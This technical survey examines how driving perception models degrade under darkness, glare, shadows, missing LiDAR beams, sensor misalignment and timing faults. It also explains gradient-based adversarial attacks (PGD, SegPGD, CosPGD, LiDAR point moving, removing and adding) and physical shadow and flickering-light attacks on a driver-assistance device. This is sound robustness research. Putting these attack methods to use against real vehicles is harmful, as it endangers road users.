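A camera pixel counts electrons released by incoming photons. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects S electrons on average, its count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √S. This variation is called *shot noise*. The signal-to-noise ratio is S/√S, or √S, so reducing the light to a hundredth reduces the ratio to a tenth. *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) uses this rule for shot noise to make dark training images.

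Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a slightly lighter wall. By day, a wall pixel collects 10,000 electrons and a coat pixel 8,000. The noise in the difference between two pixels is the square root of the sum of their counts.

| Image | Wall | Coat | Difference | Noise | Difference ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 134 | 14.9 |
| Day image, all values divided by 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.34 | 14.9 |
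| Real scene with 1/100 of the light | 100 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 1.5 |
| The same, amplified 100 times | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,342 | 1.5 |

Dividing the finished image by 100 shrinks the noise along with the signal, so the coat stands out as well as before. When the scene itself is dark, about one coat pixel in 15 is brighter than the wall pixel beside it. Raising the camera's *gain*, the amplification of its signal, restores the brightness but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio at 1.5. Averaging over n pixels multiplies this ratio by √n, so a nearby coat that covers 400 pixels has a ratio of about 30 and is still easy to separate from the wall, but a distant one that covers four has a ratio of only 3.

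The electronics add *read noise*, which does not shrink with the light and so matters most in near darkness. *SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, combines the two kinds of noise:

$$I_{\text{noisy}} = k\cdot\text{Poisson}\!\left(\frac{e\,I_{\text{lin}}}{k}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\text{read}}^{2})$$

The program converts the stored value back to linear light, I_lin. It then scales the light by an exposure factor e, draws a random count using the camera's gain k, and adds read noise with standard deviation σ_read. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) already paired darkening with this kind of noise. Some programs approximate the random count with a bell curve, which *ELVIS* (2025) describes as adequate in bright light but inaccurate in low light. For a pixel with an expected count of two electrons, a bell curve with the right spread gives a negative count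 about 8% of the time.

In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) measured how much low light reduces a person detector's accuracy. They took raw sensor data for 500 brightly lit people and reduced the electron counts step by step with realistic noise, once with the gain fixed and once with the gain raised to compensate. They measured accuracy as mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

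| Mean electrons per pixel | mAP, gain fixed | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,697 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Raising the gain doesn't remove shot noise, yet it recovered most of the loss. At 14 electrons, dimness lowered this detector's score by about 0.16 and noise lowered it by only about 0.04. The photon argument is correct as physics, but down to quite low light levels, shot noise accounts for less of the loss than one might expect. This detector had been fine-tuned on unprocessed images, so noise might do more harm to one trained only on ordinary daytime pictures.

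Pais and colleagues also compared darkened images with real low-light images of people of similar size, which gave an mAP of 0.30. Darkening alone gave 0.26, which is too low because a real camera would have raised its gain. Raising the gain without adding noise gave 0.33, which is too high, and adding noise brought it to 0.31. Results varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between runs, so only the version with both corrections matches the real images within that margin. *DarkQA* (2025), a benchmark of indoor scenes, provides each image with and without sensor noise at five levels of darkness, so testers can also separate the effect of noise from that of darkness.

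### Lamps, exposure and real night

Night also changes where the light falls. Headlights and street lamps leave bright patches beside black ones, a pattern that no single scale factor can produce. *DepthDark* (2025) partly simulates night by pasting lamp flares into daytime images and adding four kinds of sensor noise. Cameras use longer exposures as well as higher gain in the dark, and the longer exposures blur anything that moves.

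Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded real pairs of day and night images for *DarkDriving* because they consider darkened daytime images unrealistic, as these miss the changes in vehicle and street lighting. On a closed test field, an automated car drove the same routes by day and by night, past parked cars and street lamps that the team set to 12 lighting conditions. This produced 9,538 pairs of images aligned to within a few centimetres. The camera took ten frames per second by day and six at night, to allow longer exposures. The car drove at about 9 miles per hour to avoid motion blur, so the dataset lacks the blur that long exposures cause at normal speeds.

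YOLOv11, a 2D detector trained on everyday photographs, reached an AP of 0.316 for cars at night, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. After further training on daytime images from the same test field, its AP at night fell to 0.166. The extra training seems to have made the detector more dependent on daylight. Wang and colleagues list no daytime scores beside these, so the loss from day to night is unknown, although their aligned pairs would be ideal for measuring it.

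### Glare

Too much light also destroys information. *SpaceDG* simulates over-exposure by multiplying the light by a large factor and reducing every value above the sensor's maximum to that maximum. A white lane marking at 1.5 times the maximum and grey asphalt at 1.1 times both become pure white, and no later processing can separate them. Simulators can produce glare by moving the sun, as *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) does in a run that also includes an altered stop sign.

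The GLARE dataset contains real images of traffic signs with four types of glare, from an isolated sun to glare caused by the camera. However, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found that the glare in the dataset is mostly in the sky and seldom on the sign. A good score on GLARE is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a washed-out sign.

*High-dynamic-range* (HDR) processing is commonly used for scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. The camera takes several exposures in quick succession and fuses them, using the short ones for the bright areas and the long ones for the dark areas. This assumes that the light stays steady between exposures.

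### Shadows and reflections on the lane

A shadow changes only part of the image, and on a road it can look like a lane marking. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built LanEvil++, a benchmark that tests lane perception on such patterns, which they call environmental illusions. They chose 14 types, partly from US and British crash records, and rendered them at five severity levels in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. LanEvil++ has 94 editable 3D scenes, 40,000 clean training images and 50,292 test images, of which 36,041 contain an illusion and the rest are clean for comparison.

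The benchmark covers seven conventional lane detectors, which mark lanes in an image, and four *vision-language models*, which take short video clips with written questions and answer in text. The table gives the average loss in points.

| Category | Types | Lane detectors, accuracy | Lane detectors, F1 | Vision-language models, GPT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.59 | 3.92 | 1.16 |
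| Traffic obstruction | pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 2.96 | 7.20 | 3.26 |
| Shadow | street lights, fences, rails, wires | 7.20 | 12.80 | 0.56 |
| Reflection | sunlight, street lights, vehicles | 6.95 | 13.39 | 2.85 |

Overall, the lane detectors' accuracy fell by 5.27 points and their F1 by 10.49. Accuracy is the share of labelled lane points that the model places within 20 pixels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a lane counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct. A few misplaced points can make a whole lane count as missed, which helps to explain why F1 fell further. Shadow reduced accuracy the most, but reflection reduced F1 slightly more, so the two are about equally harmful.

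GANet lost the most accuracy, 7.53 points. On clean images, LaneFormer (89.98%) and CLRNet (88.21%) scored slightly higher than GANet (88.08%), although Zhang and colleagues describe GANet as the best model. LaneFormer lost only 5.29 points, so a high clean score did not always come with a large loss. UFLD lost the largest share of its clean F1 score, 26%, compared with 18% for GANet.

The averages also obscure how steeply the damage rises with severity. Accuracy fell by 2.51 points at the lowest severity level and by 19.07 at the highest. Even if the three levels in between reduced accuracy no more than the lowest did, an equal average over all five would be 5.8 points. The reported figure is 5.27, so it probably gives more weight to the mild images.

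For the vision-language models, the *GPT score* is ChatGPT's rating of how well an answer matches the expected one. It fell by 2.03 points on average, and shadow lowered it the least. (Zhang and colleagues give 3.51 as the average loss from traffic obstruction, but the scores of their four models average 3.26.) They suggest that these models attend to different parts of the scene. A simpler explanation is that only one of the six question types is specifically about recognising lanes, and a model can describe the weather correctly while misreading a shadow. Zhang and colleagues also report fine-tuning these models on LanEvil++, although they describe its language part as a test set only. If the models trained on clips similar to those in the test, the losses would look smaller.

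Tests with small robots gave a much worse result. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four routes on a tabletop road, using overhead lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to represent road damage. A run counted as a success if the robot finished without a collision.

| Robot | Perception | Successful runs, no illusions | Successful runs, with illusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBot | LaneATT, a lane detector | 32 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
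| LIMO | vision-language models | 23 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The vision-language models scored only a point or two lower on questions about shadow and road damage, but the robot they steered rarely finished. The results do not separate the effect of shadow from that of road damage. The control software may also have magnified small errors. For example, JetBot chose only between left, right and straight ahead, once every half second.

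### When someone places the light

With light and shadow, the only difference between a corruption and an attack may be whether someone made the pattern on purpose. Shadows had troubled sign recognition for years before *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) presented them as an attack, as *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) points out. In LanEvil++, sunlight passing through railings can cast bright lines on the road that resemble lane markings. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) studies similar lines cast deliberately. These caused driving violations in up to 100% of simulated runs, and in a physical test a car with a comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device, left its lane. In a simulated drive, 83.6% of human participants did not notice the pattern. A small average drop in performance under naturally occurring shadows is therefore not evidence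 that a system is safe against a deliberate one.

HDR cameras fuse several exposures into one image, and flickering light can spoil the result because an LED lamp may be on during one exposure and off during the next. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused such mismatches with pulsed light. They tested eight cameras and compared the results with those under steady light and under light that flashed at random frequencies. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50.0% of frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and 24.9% were at least 80% darker than under random flashing. For a Wyze home security camera, the figures were 33.7% and 33.5%. Several other cameras produced brighter images. One camera without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27.0% of frames compared with steady light and 30.3% compared with random flashing, though it rarely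 lost 80%, so HDR fusion may not explain all of the darkening.

Domeke and colleagues then tested a comma 3X in a parked car. The image area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of frames, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. In the median frame, however, that area was brighter than without the attack. The areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian never darkened severely, despite nearby glare. The screen stopped showing a planned or blocked path, but Domeke and colleagues did not examine the device's internal state and do not claim that detection or planning failed. The conditions favoured the attack, since in tests on two other cameras the effect weakened with distance and was much smaller in brighter surroundings.

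This failure happens while the camera is still assembling the picture, so a test that alters finished images cannot reproduce it. The defence also has to work during assembly. In a simulated camera with three exposures, Domeke and colleagues discarded any exposure with abnormal brightness, which reduced the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. They corrupted only the longest exposure, and caution that a harmless sudden change of light could also make the camera discard a good exposure.

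## Missing, sparse and badly timed sensor data

Sensors can also fail in clear weather and good light. Dust can cover part of a LiDAR, a dark car can reflect almost no light back to it, a camera can drop a frame, or a scan can reach the computer late. To simulate these faults, researchers delete readings or change when they arrive, and mostly leave the remaining values unchanged. Attackers can also remove LiDAR points deliberately, but in the tests below, researchers choose what to remove without regard to the model.

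### Deleting beams, points and echoes

A spinning LiDAR carries a column of lasers, each at a fixed vertical angle. As the column turns, each laser traces one ring of points, which researchers call a *beam* or *layer*. Three of the eight corruptions that Kong and colleagues defined delete points from these rings:

- *Beam missing* picks beams at random and deletes all their points, to imitate dust or insects on the sensor.
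- *Incomplete echo* deletes 75%, 85% or 95% of the points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles, to imitate dark paint. The labelled boxes stay where they were.
- *Cross-sensor* removes some of the beams and then keeps every second point on the rest, to imitate a cheaper LiDAR.

For the first and third, the appendix to *Robo3D* lists the number of beams to drop from a 64-beam scan as 48 (light), 32 (moderate) and 16 (heavy). Read literally, that would make the heavy level the mildest. The numbers make sense if they are the beams kept. A heavy cross-sensor scan would then have 16 of the 64 beams and half of their points, or about an eighth of the original points.

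The cross-sensor corruption degraded all five nuScenes detectors and five of the seven KITTI detectors more than any of the other seven corruptions did. On nuScenes, CenterPoint-HR had the highest clean NDS, 50.31, but fell to 23.38 under this corruption, below PointPillars, which had the lowest clean NDS and fell from 43.33 to 25.00. On KITTI, the point-based PointRCNN kept 78% of its clean AP, while the other six detectors kept between 56% and 70%.

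Kong and colleagues conclude that point-based models cope better when many points are missing. Their segmentation results on SemanticKITTI support this: the four point-based models had 12% to 16% less error than the baseline under the cross-sensor corruption. On nuScenes, however, WaffleIron, the only one of the four with reported results, had 14% more error than the baseline. The range-image models CENet and FIDNet did worst on nuScenes, keeping about a third of their clean mIoU, probably because deleted beams leave whole rows of the range image empty.

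Kong and colleagues also suspect that models trained on sparse scans are fragile when points disappear across the whole scan. CenterPoint kept 66% of its score on KITTI and 56% on nuScenes, although the heaviest nuScenes setting removes a smaller share of the scan. This is weak support because the KITTI score is AP and the nuScenes score is NDS.

### Why the pattern of loss matters

*Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* (Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of thinning a LiDAR scan, removing whole layers and deleting points at random. Each model was trained on full scans and given thinned ones only at test time. The scores are mAP on nuScenes. BEVFusion here is the model by Liang and colleagues, with PointPillars as its LiDAR branch, not the other fusion model of the same name.

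| LiDAR input | BEVFusion | TransFusion | PointPillars (LiDAR only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 32 layers | 54.01 | 58.95 | 39.71 |
| random 50% of points | 51.22 | 53.79 | 36.39 |
| 16 layers | 47.52 | 42.40 | 28.64 |
| 4 layers | 42.10 | 27.06 | 15.61 |
| 1 layer | 15.23 | 2.22 | 0.64 |

BEVFusion lost 5.2% of its score when half the points were deleted at random and 12.0% when half the layers were removed. TransFusion lost 8.7% and 28.1%. The two methods may not remove exactly the same number of points, because layers aimed at the sky return few points and layers aimed at the road return many, and Kårefjärds and colleagues do not state which 16 layers they kept. Their KITTI results cannot resolve this, because in those tests they went straight from 64 layers to 16.

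Geometry explains most of the difference. Suppose a LiDAR's beams are 1.33° apart and it takes a reading every 0.33° as it turns. At 40 metres, the beams are 0.93 metres apart and the points along each beam are 0.23 metres apart. The back of a car, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, catches one or two beams with about eight points on each. If the tester deletes each point with a probability of one half, a row of eight has a 1 in 256 chance of disappearing completely. If the tester removes every second beam, the remaining beams are 1.86 metres apart and the car falls between two of them about 19% of the time. Even when one beam still hits the car, it gives the model no information about the car's height.

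*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) includes two harsher ways to lose half the data. One deletes every point outside a 180° field of view, as if the car had only a forward-facing LiDAR. The other gives each object a 50% chance of losing all its points. A version of TransFusion with a clean mAP of 66.9 fell to 29.3 with the limited field of view and 34.6 with the missing object points. Depending on the pattern, losing "half the data" left this model with 91%, 72%, 52% or 44% of its clean score.

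In the field-of-view tests, TransFusion kept 44% of its score with 180° of LiDAR and 30% with 120°. These shares are slightly below the fraction of the circle that the LiDAR still covered, even though the cameras covered all of it, so TransFusion apparently found almost nothing where it had only images. With no LiDAR points, it and the two other fusion models in the benchmark scored zero, while DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.9. The benchmark's proposed standard is that a fusion model with one failed sensor should do at least as well as a model that uses only the other sensor. None of the three fusion models met this standard, which seems a reasonable minimum.

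Since the pattern of loss on the road is hard to predict, Kong and colleagues trained a segmentation model on randomly thinned copies of its scans. The model's error relative to the baseline, averaged over all eight corruptions, fell from 97.4% to 96.1%. Random thinning is the mildest of the patterns above, which may be one reason the gain was small.

### Real sensors with fewer beams

Deleting beams is a convenient way to imitate a sensor with fewer beams, because the scene and the labels stay the same. Kong and colleagues chose it because two real datasets also differ in how people labelled them. However, a real sensor with fewer beams often has a different beam arrangement.

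In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much beam arrangement matters. They mounted four LiDARs with 16, 32, 80 and 128 beams in turn on the same roadside bracket and drove the same cars and bicycles past at 10 kilometres per hour. The 16-beam and 32-beam sensors lost the targets' points at shorter distances. The 80-beam and 128-beam sensors gave similar results, because their downward beams have nearly the same layout and most of the extra 48 point above the horizon. They therefore count *effective beams*, those angled to hit the target. They calculate that 80 evenly spaced beams would put only about a third as many on the target as the real 80-beam sensor, which packs its beams more closely where the traffic is. Their LiDARs were stationary, but the geometry is the same on a car. A test that deletes every second beam from an evenly spaced scan can't reproduce a sensor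 with unevenly spaced beams.

Transfer between real sensors remains difficult. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) trains segmentation models on one of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open and tests them on another. KITTI's LiDAR has 64 beams and turns 10 times a second, nuScenes's has 32 and turns 20 times, and Waymo combines several units. The method trains models with denser scenes, built by accumulating points from many scans. But transfer to or from KITTI was slightly worse than with the ordinary segmentation model, and the older method 3DLabelProp did better overall.

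On nuScenes, the same paper merges the last five scans into one input, as is common practice. If Kårefjärds and colleagues also merged scans, that may have widened the gap in their results. Random deletion leaves different holes in each scan, so merging fills some of them, but a missing layer is missing from every scan.

Switching to another dataset changes the city and the labels as well as the sensor. *LightLoc++* (2026) avoids this by using recordings of the same places made with several LiDARs. The task is localisation, working out the car's own position from a scan. Models trained and tested on the same sensor did reasonably well, and transfer to a much sparser sensor was the hardest case. The sensor's mounting position also matters. *GBlobs* (2025) describes a track of the 2025 RoboSense Challenge that supplied simulated scans from four known mounting positions for training and kept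 the test positions secret.

### Cameras and LiDAR out of line

A fusion model needs *calibration*, the measured position and angle of each sensor, to match camera pixels to LiDAR points. Vibration, knocks and heat can move a sensor after calibration. The test simulates this by adding a random shift or rotation to the calibration, so the camera and LiDAR recordings are unchanged but no longer line up.

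Kårefjärds and colleagues applied this to several ways of combining image and LiDAR features. BEVFusion's method had an mAP of 57.20 when aligned, 56.23 with shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 49.18 with shifts of up to a metre. Rotations of up to 1° reduced it to 54.51, and rotations of up to 3° to 46.40. Kårefjärds and colleagues report that their own fusion step is more robust, and one version of it scored 49.36 with rotations of up to 3°. But that version was trained with small amounts of noise in its last round of training. Without the noise, their design scored below BEVFusion's in four of the five misaligned conditions, so the training probably explains the improvement. Training BEVFusion's fusion step with the same noise would have settled the question, but they did not do this.

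In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, rotations of up to 5°, drawn separately for each camera, lowered MVX-Net's score from 61.0 to 50.8 but TransFusion's only from 66.9 to 66.5. TransFusion gains just 1.5 points of NDS from using cameras, so it loses little when they are misaligned.

A rotation error displaces points more the farther away they are. An error of 1° moves a point by 0.87 metres at 50 metres and by 6.1 metres at 350 metres. Public datasets barely show this effect, since Waymo's 3D labels end at about 85 metres and KITTI's at about 70. In *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles*, Xia, Fadadu and colleagues (2024) used private data from the company Aurora with labels up to 500 metres away, because heavy lorries need a long distance to stop. They rotated the LiDAR data by up to 1° and measured F1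 for vehicles, counting a detection as correct at an IoU of only 0.1.

| SpotNet, a fusion detector | 200–300 m | 300–400 m | 400–500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | 0.804 | 0.734 | 0.640 |
| misaligned | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.220 |
| misaligned, after training on rotated data | 0.789 | 0.718 | 0.601 |

Training on rotated data recovered nearly all of the loss and lowered the score on aligned data by at most 0.02. The retrained model also estimates the misalignment, but using that estimate to correct the input improved the 300–400 metre score only from 0.718 to 0.721. On the short-range Waymo data, misalignments of up to 5° lowered the F1 for 2D detection from 0.693 to 0.640. A small rotation that looks harmless on nuScenes or Waymo can therefore be serious on a motorway. Xia and colleagues also found that some of their supposedly aligned recordings were misaligned.

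### Frozen, dropped and late frames

Testers perturb timing in four simple ways. A *frozen-frame* test repeats the previous reading while the labels keep advancing. A *dropped-frame* test removes a reading. Random drops make the intervals between readings uneven, which can mislead a model that assumes a fixed interval. If frames come ten times a second and one is missing, a car travelling at 15 metres per second appears to jump 3 metres in one step, and the model may estimate its speed as 30 metres per second. An *asynchronous* test pairs the current reading from one sensor with an older reading from another. A *latency* test delays the model's output and scores it against the state of the world when the output arrives.

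*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* froze between 10% and 90% of frames, which were scattered in some runs and consecutive in others. In both cases, mAP on nuScenes fell roughly in proportion to the share of frozen frames, so the full comparison uses only the 50% setting.

| Model | Sensors | Clean | LiDAR frozen | Cameras frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.8 | 26.1 | – |
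| DETR3D | cameras | 34.9 | – | 17.3 |
| PointAugmenting | both | 46.9 | 25.3 | 42.1 |
| MVX-Net | both | 61.0 | 35.2 | 48.3 |
| TransFusion | both | 66.9 | 33.4 | 65.9 |

A straight line is what one would expect if every frozen frame does about the same damage. If p is the share of frozen frames, s the score on fresh frames and f the score on frozen ones, the total is roughly

$$(1-p)\,s+p\,f$$

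AP is not exactly an average over frames, but treating it as one is close enough for a rough estimate. TransFusion lost half its score when half its LiDAR frames froze, which puts f near zero. That is plausible on nuScenes, whose labelled frames are half a second apart. If the toolkit repeats the previous labelled frame, a car moving at 15 metres per second is 7.5 metres from its old position, well outside the loosest matching limit of 4 metres. A longer freeze can hardly lower the score further, which would explain why consecutive and scattered freezes gave similar lines. The test therefore helps measure the effect of how often a sensor freezes, but it provides little evidence about delays of a few hundredths of a second.

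Short delays matter too. A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds. If a typical vehicle box lags by this much, it no longer counts as a match on Waymo Open, and on nuScenes it matches only under the two looser limits. Software can use the self-driving car's measured movement to remove the error caused by that movement. If the self-driving car is also travelling at 15 metres per second, parked cars appear 1.5 metres out of place, and the correction removes this shift. An oncoming car at the same speed appears 3 metres out of place before the correction and 1.5 metres after it.

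Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncBEV*, tested fusion models with camera and LiDAR data up to half a second apart. They note that sensors run at different rates and that programs competing for the same computer delay some of the data, but that detectors learn from well-synchronised recordings. AsyncBEV estimates a velocity for each cell of a map seen from above and multiplies it by the known time offset to move the older features to where they should be now. At the full half second, this raised the fusion models' NDS on moving objects by 16.6% (CMT) and 11.9% (UniBEV), compared with correcting only for the car's own movement. The method relies on knowing the offset, so a wrong timestamp would lead to a wrong correction. Two earlier models for asynchronous driving data, StreamingFlow and TimeAlign, instead run a recurrent network over a long history of frames to predict the features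 at the required moment, which takes much more computation.

Delays are harder to avoid when vehicles share what they see by radio, because each has its own clock and the network can lose data. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) tests both faults together. It delays the features from other vehicles and deletes contiguous blocks of the feature map to imitate a burst of lost packets. Its model lost performance more gradually than an earlier model, LRCP. The paper describes the deletion as a worst-case stand-in for radio faults, so the result does not estimate how a real network behaves.

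### Why single-frame tests miss timing faults

Most of the corruption benchmarks in the earlier sections score each frame separately. A model without memory would get the same score if the tester shuffled the frames of a drive, so the score cannot depend on timing. A frozen frame shows the scene as it was a moment ago, so it counts as clean when scored against its own labels. The fault shows only when the tester scores it against the labels for the present. Latency doesn't affect the score either, because the benchmark uses the labels from the moment of recording, however long the model takes to finish.

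*RCT-AD* (2026) points out that once degraded features enter a model's memory, they can affect later perception, prediction and planning. A test that damages one frame and scores only that frame misses these later errors. It also misses the benefit of memory, since a model that remembers a car from the previous frame may keep track of it through a short gap in the data.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, compared four versions of a camera model that marks vehicles on a map seen from above. The versions differed in how they used past frames. With noisy images, the single-frame version had an IoU of 15.53, and two versions that blended past and present features reached 20.17 and 22.31. The fourth predicted the map from past features and the car's own movement, without the current image, and reached 30.11. Its lead suggests that the noise had badly damaged the current features, and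 the result must also depend on how good the earlier frames were. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that such a prediction cannot include a car that has just driven into view, so their final model combines it with the current image. They also test that model on crashed cameras and lost frames, but they compared the four versions only under noise, and the ranking could change when the current image is missing altogether.

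## Attacks computed from the model

An attacker with white-box access can compute a damaging perturbation from the model. The attacker starts with the *gradient* of the loss, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each input value rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's parameters and reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss.

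### Projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks build on *projected gradient descent* (PGD), the method Mądry and colleagues used to search for the worst case. It repeats one step, typically 20 to 40 times:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_S\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the input after t steps and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient value, and Π_S moves any result outside the permitted set S back to the nearest permitted value. The table follows three pixel values through one step in the middle of a search, with a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step size of 2.

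| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127 | +0.030 | 129 | 128 |
| 64 | 58 | −0.002 | 56 | 56 |
| 253 | 254 | +0.011 | 256 | 255 |

The pixel that began at 120 stops at 128, the limit set by the budget, and the one that began at 253 stops at 255, the top of the brightness scale. The pixel that began at 64 moves the full two levels, although its gradient is only a fifteenth of the largest. If the gradients stay constant over this small change, the step raises the loss by 0.030 + 0.004 + 0.011 = 0.045.

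These small gains add up over a whole image. A nuScenes image has 4.32 million colour values. Suppose that changing any one of them by one level changes the loss by a millionth. If the attacker moves every value 8 levels in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by about 35. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically changes the loss by about 0.02. Real networks don't respond this evenly over such a range, but the estimate shows why a computed perturbation can do far more harm than noise of equal strength.

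Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared Gaussian noise with gradient-based attacks on openpilot, the driver-assistance software that runs on the comma 3X. They altered the part of each video frame that showed the car ahead and recorded how much the predicted distance to it changed. For cars within 20 metres, Gaussian noise changed the prediction by 0.30 metres on average. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step, changed it by 18.34 metres, and Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically, changed it by 34.45 metres. Between 20 and 40 metres, where the car fills less of the picture, the changes were 0.01, 4.25 and 8.43 metres, respectively.

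In their test on stop signs, by contrast, Auto-PGD did less damage than Gaussian noise. YOLOv8, a 2D detector, had an mAP of 95.09 under Auto-PGD and 70.49 under Gaussian noise. A gradient search that does less damage than random noise probably did not work properly, unless its budget was much smaller.

### When every pixel has a loss

A segmentation model assigns a class to each pixel, and plain PGD raises the sum of all the pixel losses. This is inefficient because part of the perturbation goes toward pixels that the model already gets wrong. The usual loss for a pixel is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. Its gradient with respect to the model's score for that class is p − 1. A correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.6 has a gradient of size 0.40, and a wrongly labelled one with p = 0.05 has a gradient of size 0.95. PGD gives more than twice as much weight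 to the wrong pixel, although making it more wrong doesn't lower the IoU.

SegPGD, introduced in 2022, weights the two groups of pixels differently at step t of T:

$$L_t=(1-\lambda_t)\sum_{\text{correct}}L_i+\lambda_t\sum_{\text{wrong}}L_i,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

At the start, only pixels the model labels correctly count. The weight on the wrong ones then rises towards one half, which helps keep them from becoming correct again. CosPGD (2024) drops the two groups and weights each pixel by the cosine of the angle between the model's class probabilities and the correct answer. With only two classes, the weights in the example above are 0.83 for the correct pixel and 0.05 for the wrong one. The pulls become 0.33 and 0.05, so the attack concentrates on the pixel it can still flip.

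*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents two benchmarks that apply such attacks. SemSegBench covers 76 segmentation models and four datasets. It runs PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 steps each and measures a model's reliability by the lowest resulting mIoU. At the customary ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, almost every model failed completely, so the test cannot distinguish a slightly robust model from one with no robustness.

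Model scores differed more under attacks with an ℓ2 budget. Models with higher clean scores also tended to be more robust to these attacks, and SegFormer and InternImage kept some of their performance when they had large backbones. Mask2Former withstood attacks better than InternImage despite having far fewer parameters, so size alone did not determine robustness. These results come from ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, but the benchmark's results correlate strongly across datasets, including Cityscapes, which makes the pattern more relevant to driving.

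Testers can increase the strength of an attack in stages to avoid a test that every model fails. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) does this for six LiDAR detectors, starting with a simple heuristic and then using established adversarial methods. None of the six was robust at every level, although people could still recognise the altered objects.

### Boxes, classes and confidences

An attack on a detector can lower the confidence of a real object's box, raise the confidence of a box around nothing, change a class, or move and resize a box until it no longer matches the object. Detectors are usually trained on a sum of losses for these outputs, so an attacker can raise the whole sum or just one term.

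The choice of attack target affects which failures average precision (AP) can measure. Suppose a detector finds both cars in a scene, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and reports one false car at 0.3. If an attack halves all three confidences, their order and the AP stay the same, provided the detector still outputs the boxes. But a planner that ignores boxes below 0.5 would ignore both real cars. If the attack instead raises the false car's confidence to 0.95, AP falls from 1 to 0.58 or 0.67, depending on how the benchmark smooths the precision-recall curve, although the detector still finds both real cars.

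Attacks on LiDAR detectors can affect both the confidence and the position of detections. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) perturbs the narrow wedges of a scan that matter most to the detector. Perturbing more wedges lowered both confidence and box overlap. Under most of the attacks, both detectors it tested found fewer than 60% of cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

DetecBench, which covers 61 image detectors, uses PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), a similar attack without the random starting point. On COCO, clean performance correlated strongly with performance under corruptions but at most weakly with performance under attack. The benchmark uses general attacks because those designed for detection would need adapting to each architecture. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* argues that general attacks suffice because it compares models with one another and does not need absolute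 values. This holds only if the attacks suit all the architectures about equally well, and experiments on LiDAR detectors show that this assumption can fail badly.

### Moving, removing and adding LiDAR points

An attacker can change the positions and the number of points in a LiDAR scan. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) adapted three operations from attacks on object classifiers and tested eight detectors on KITTI and Waymo Open.

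- *Moving* shifts each point pᵢ by its own vector δᵢ, with a limit ε on the length of the shift. They tried limits from 0.5 to 10 centimetres. If the search proposes a longer shift, the program shortens it and keeps its direction. With a limit of 10 centimetres, a proposed shift of (6, 6, 7) centimetres has a length of 11 and becomes about (5.5, 5.5, 6.4).
- *Removing* ranks points by *saliency*, the length of the loss gradient with respect to a point's coordinates, and deletes the highest-ranked ones. The program works in ten rounds and recalculates the gradients each time, because deleting some points changes the importance of others. The limit is a share of the scan, at most 2%.
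- *Adding* copies the most salient points and then moves the copies, leaving the originals in place. The limits are the number of copies (164 on KITTI and 500 on Waymo Open) and how far each may move, from 5 centimetres to 1 metre.

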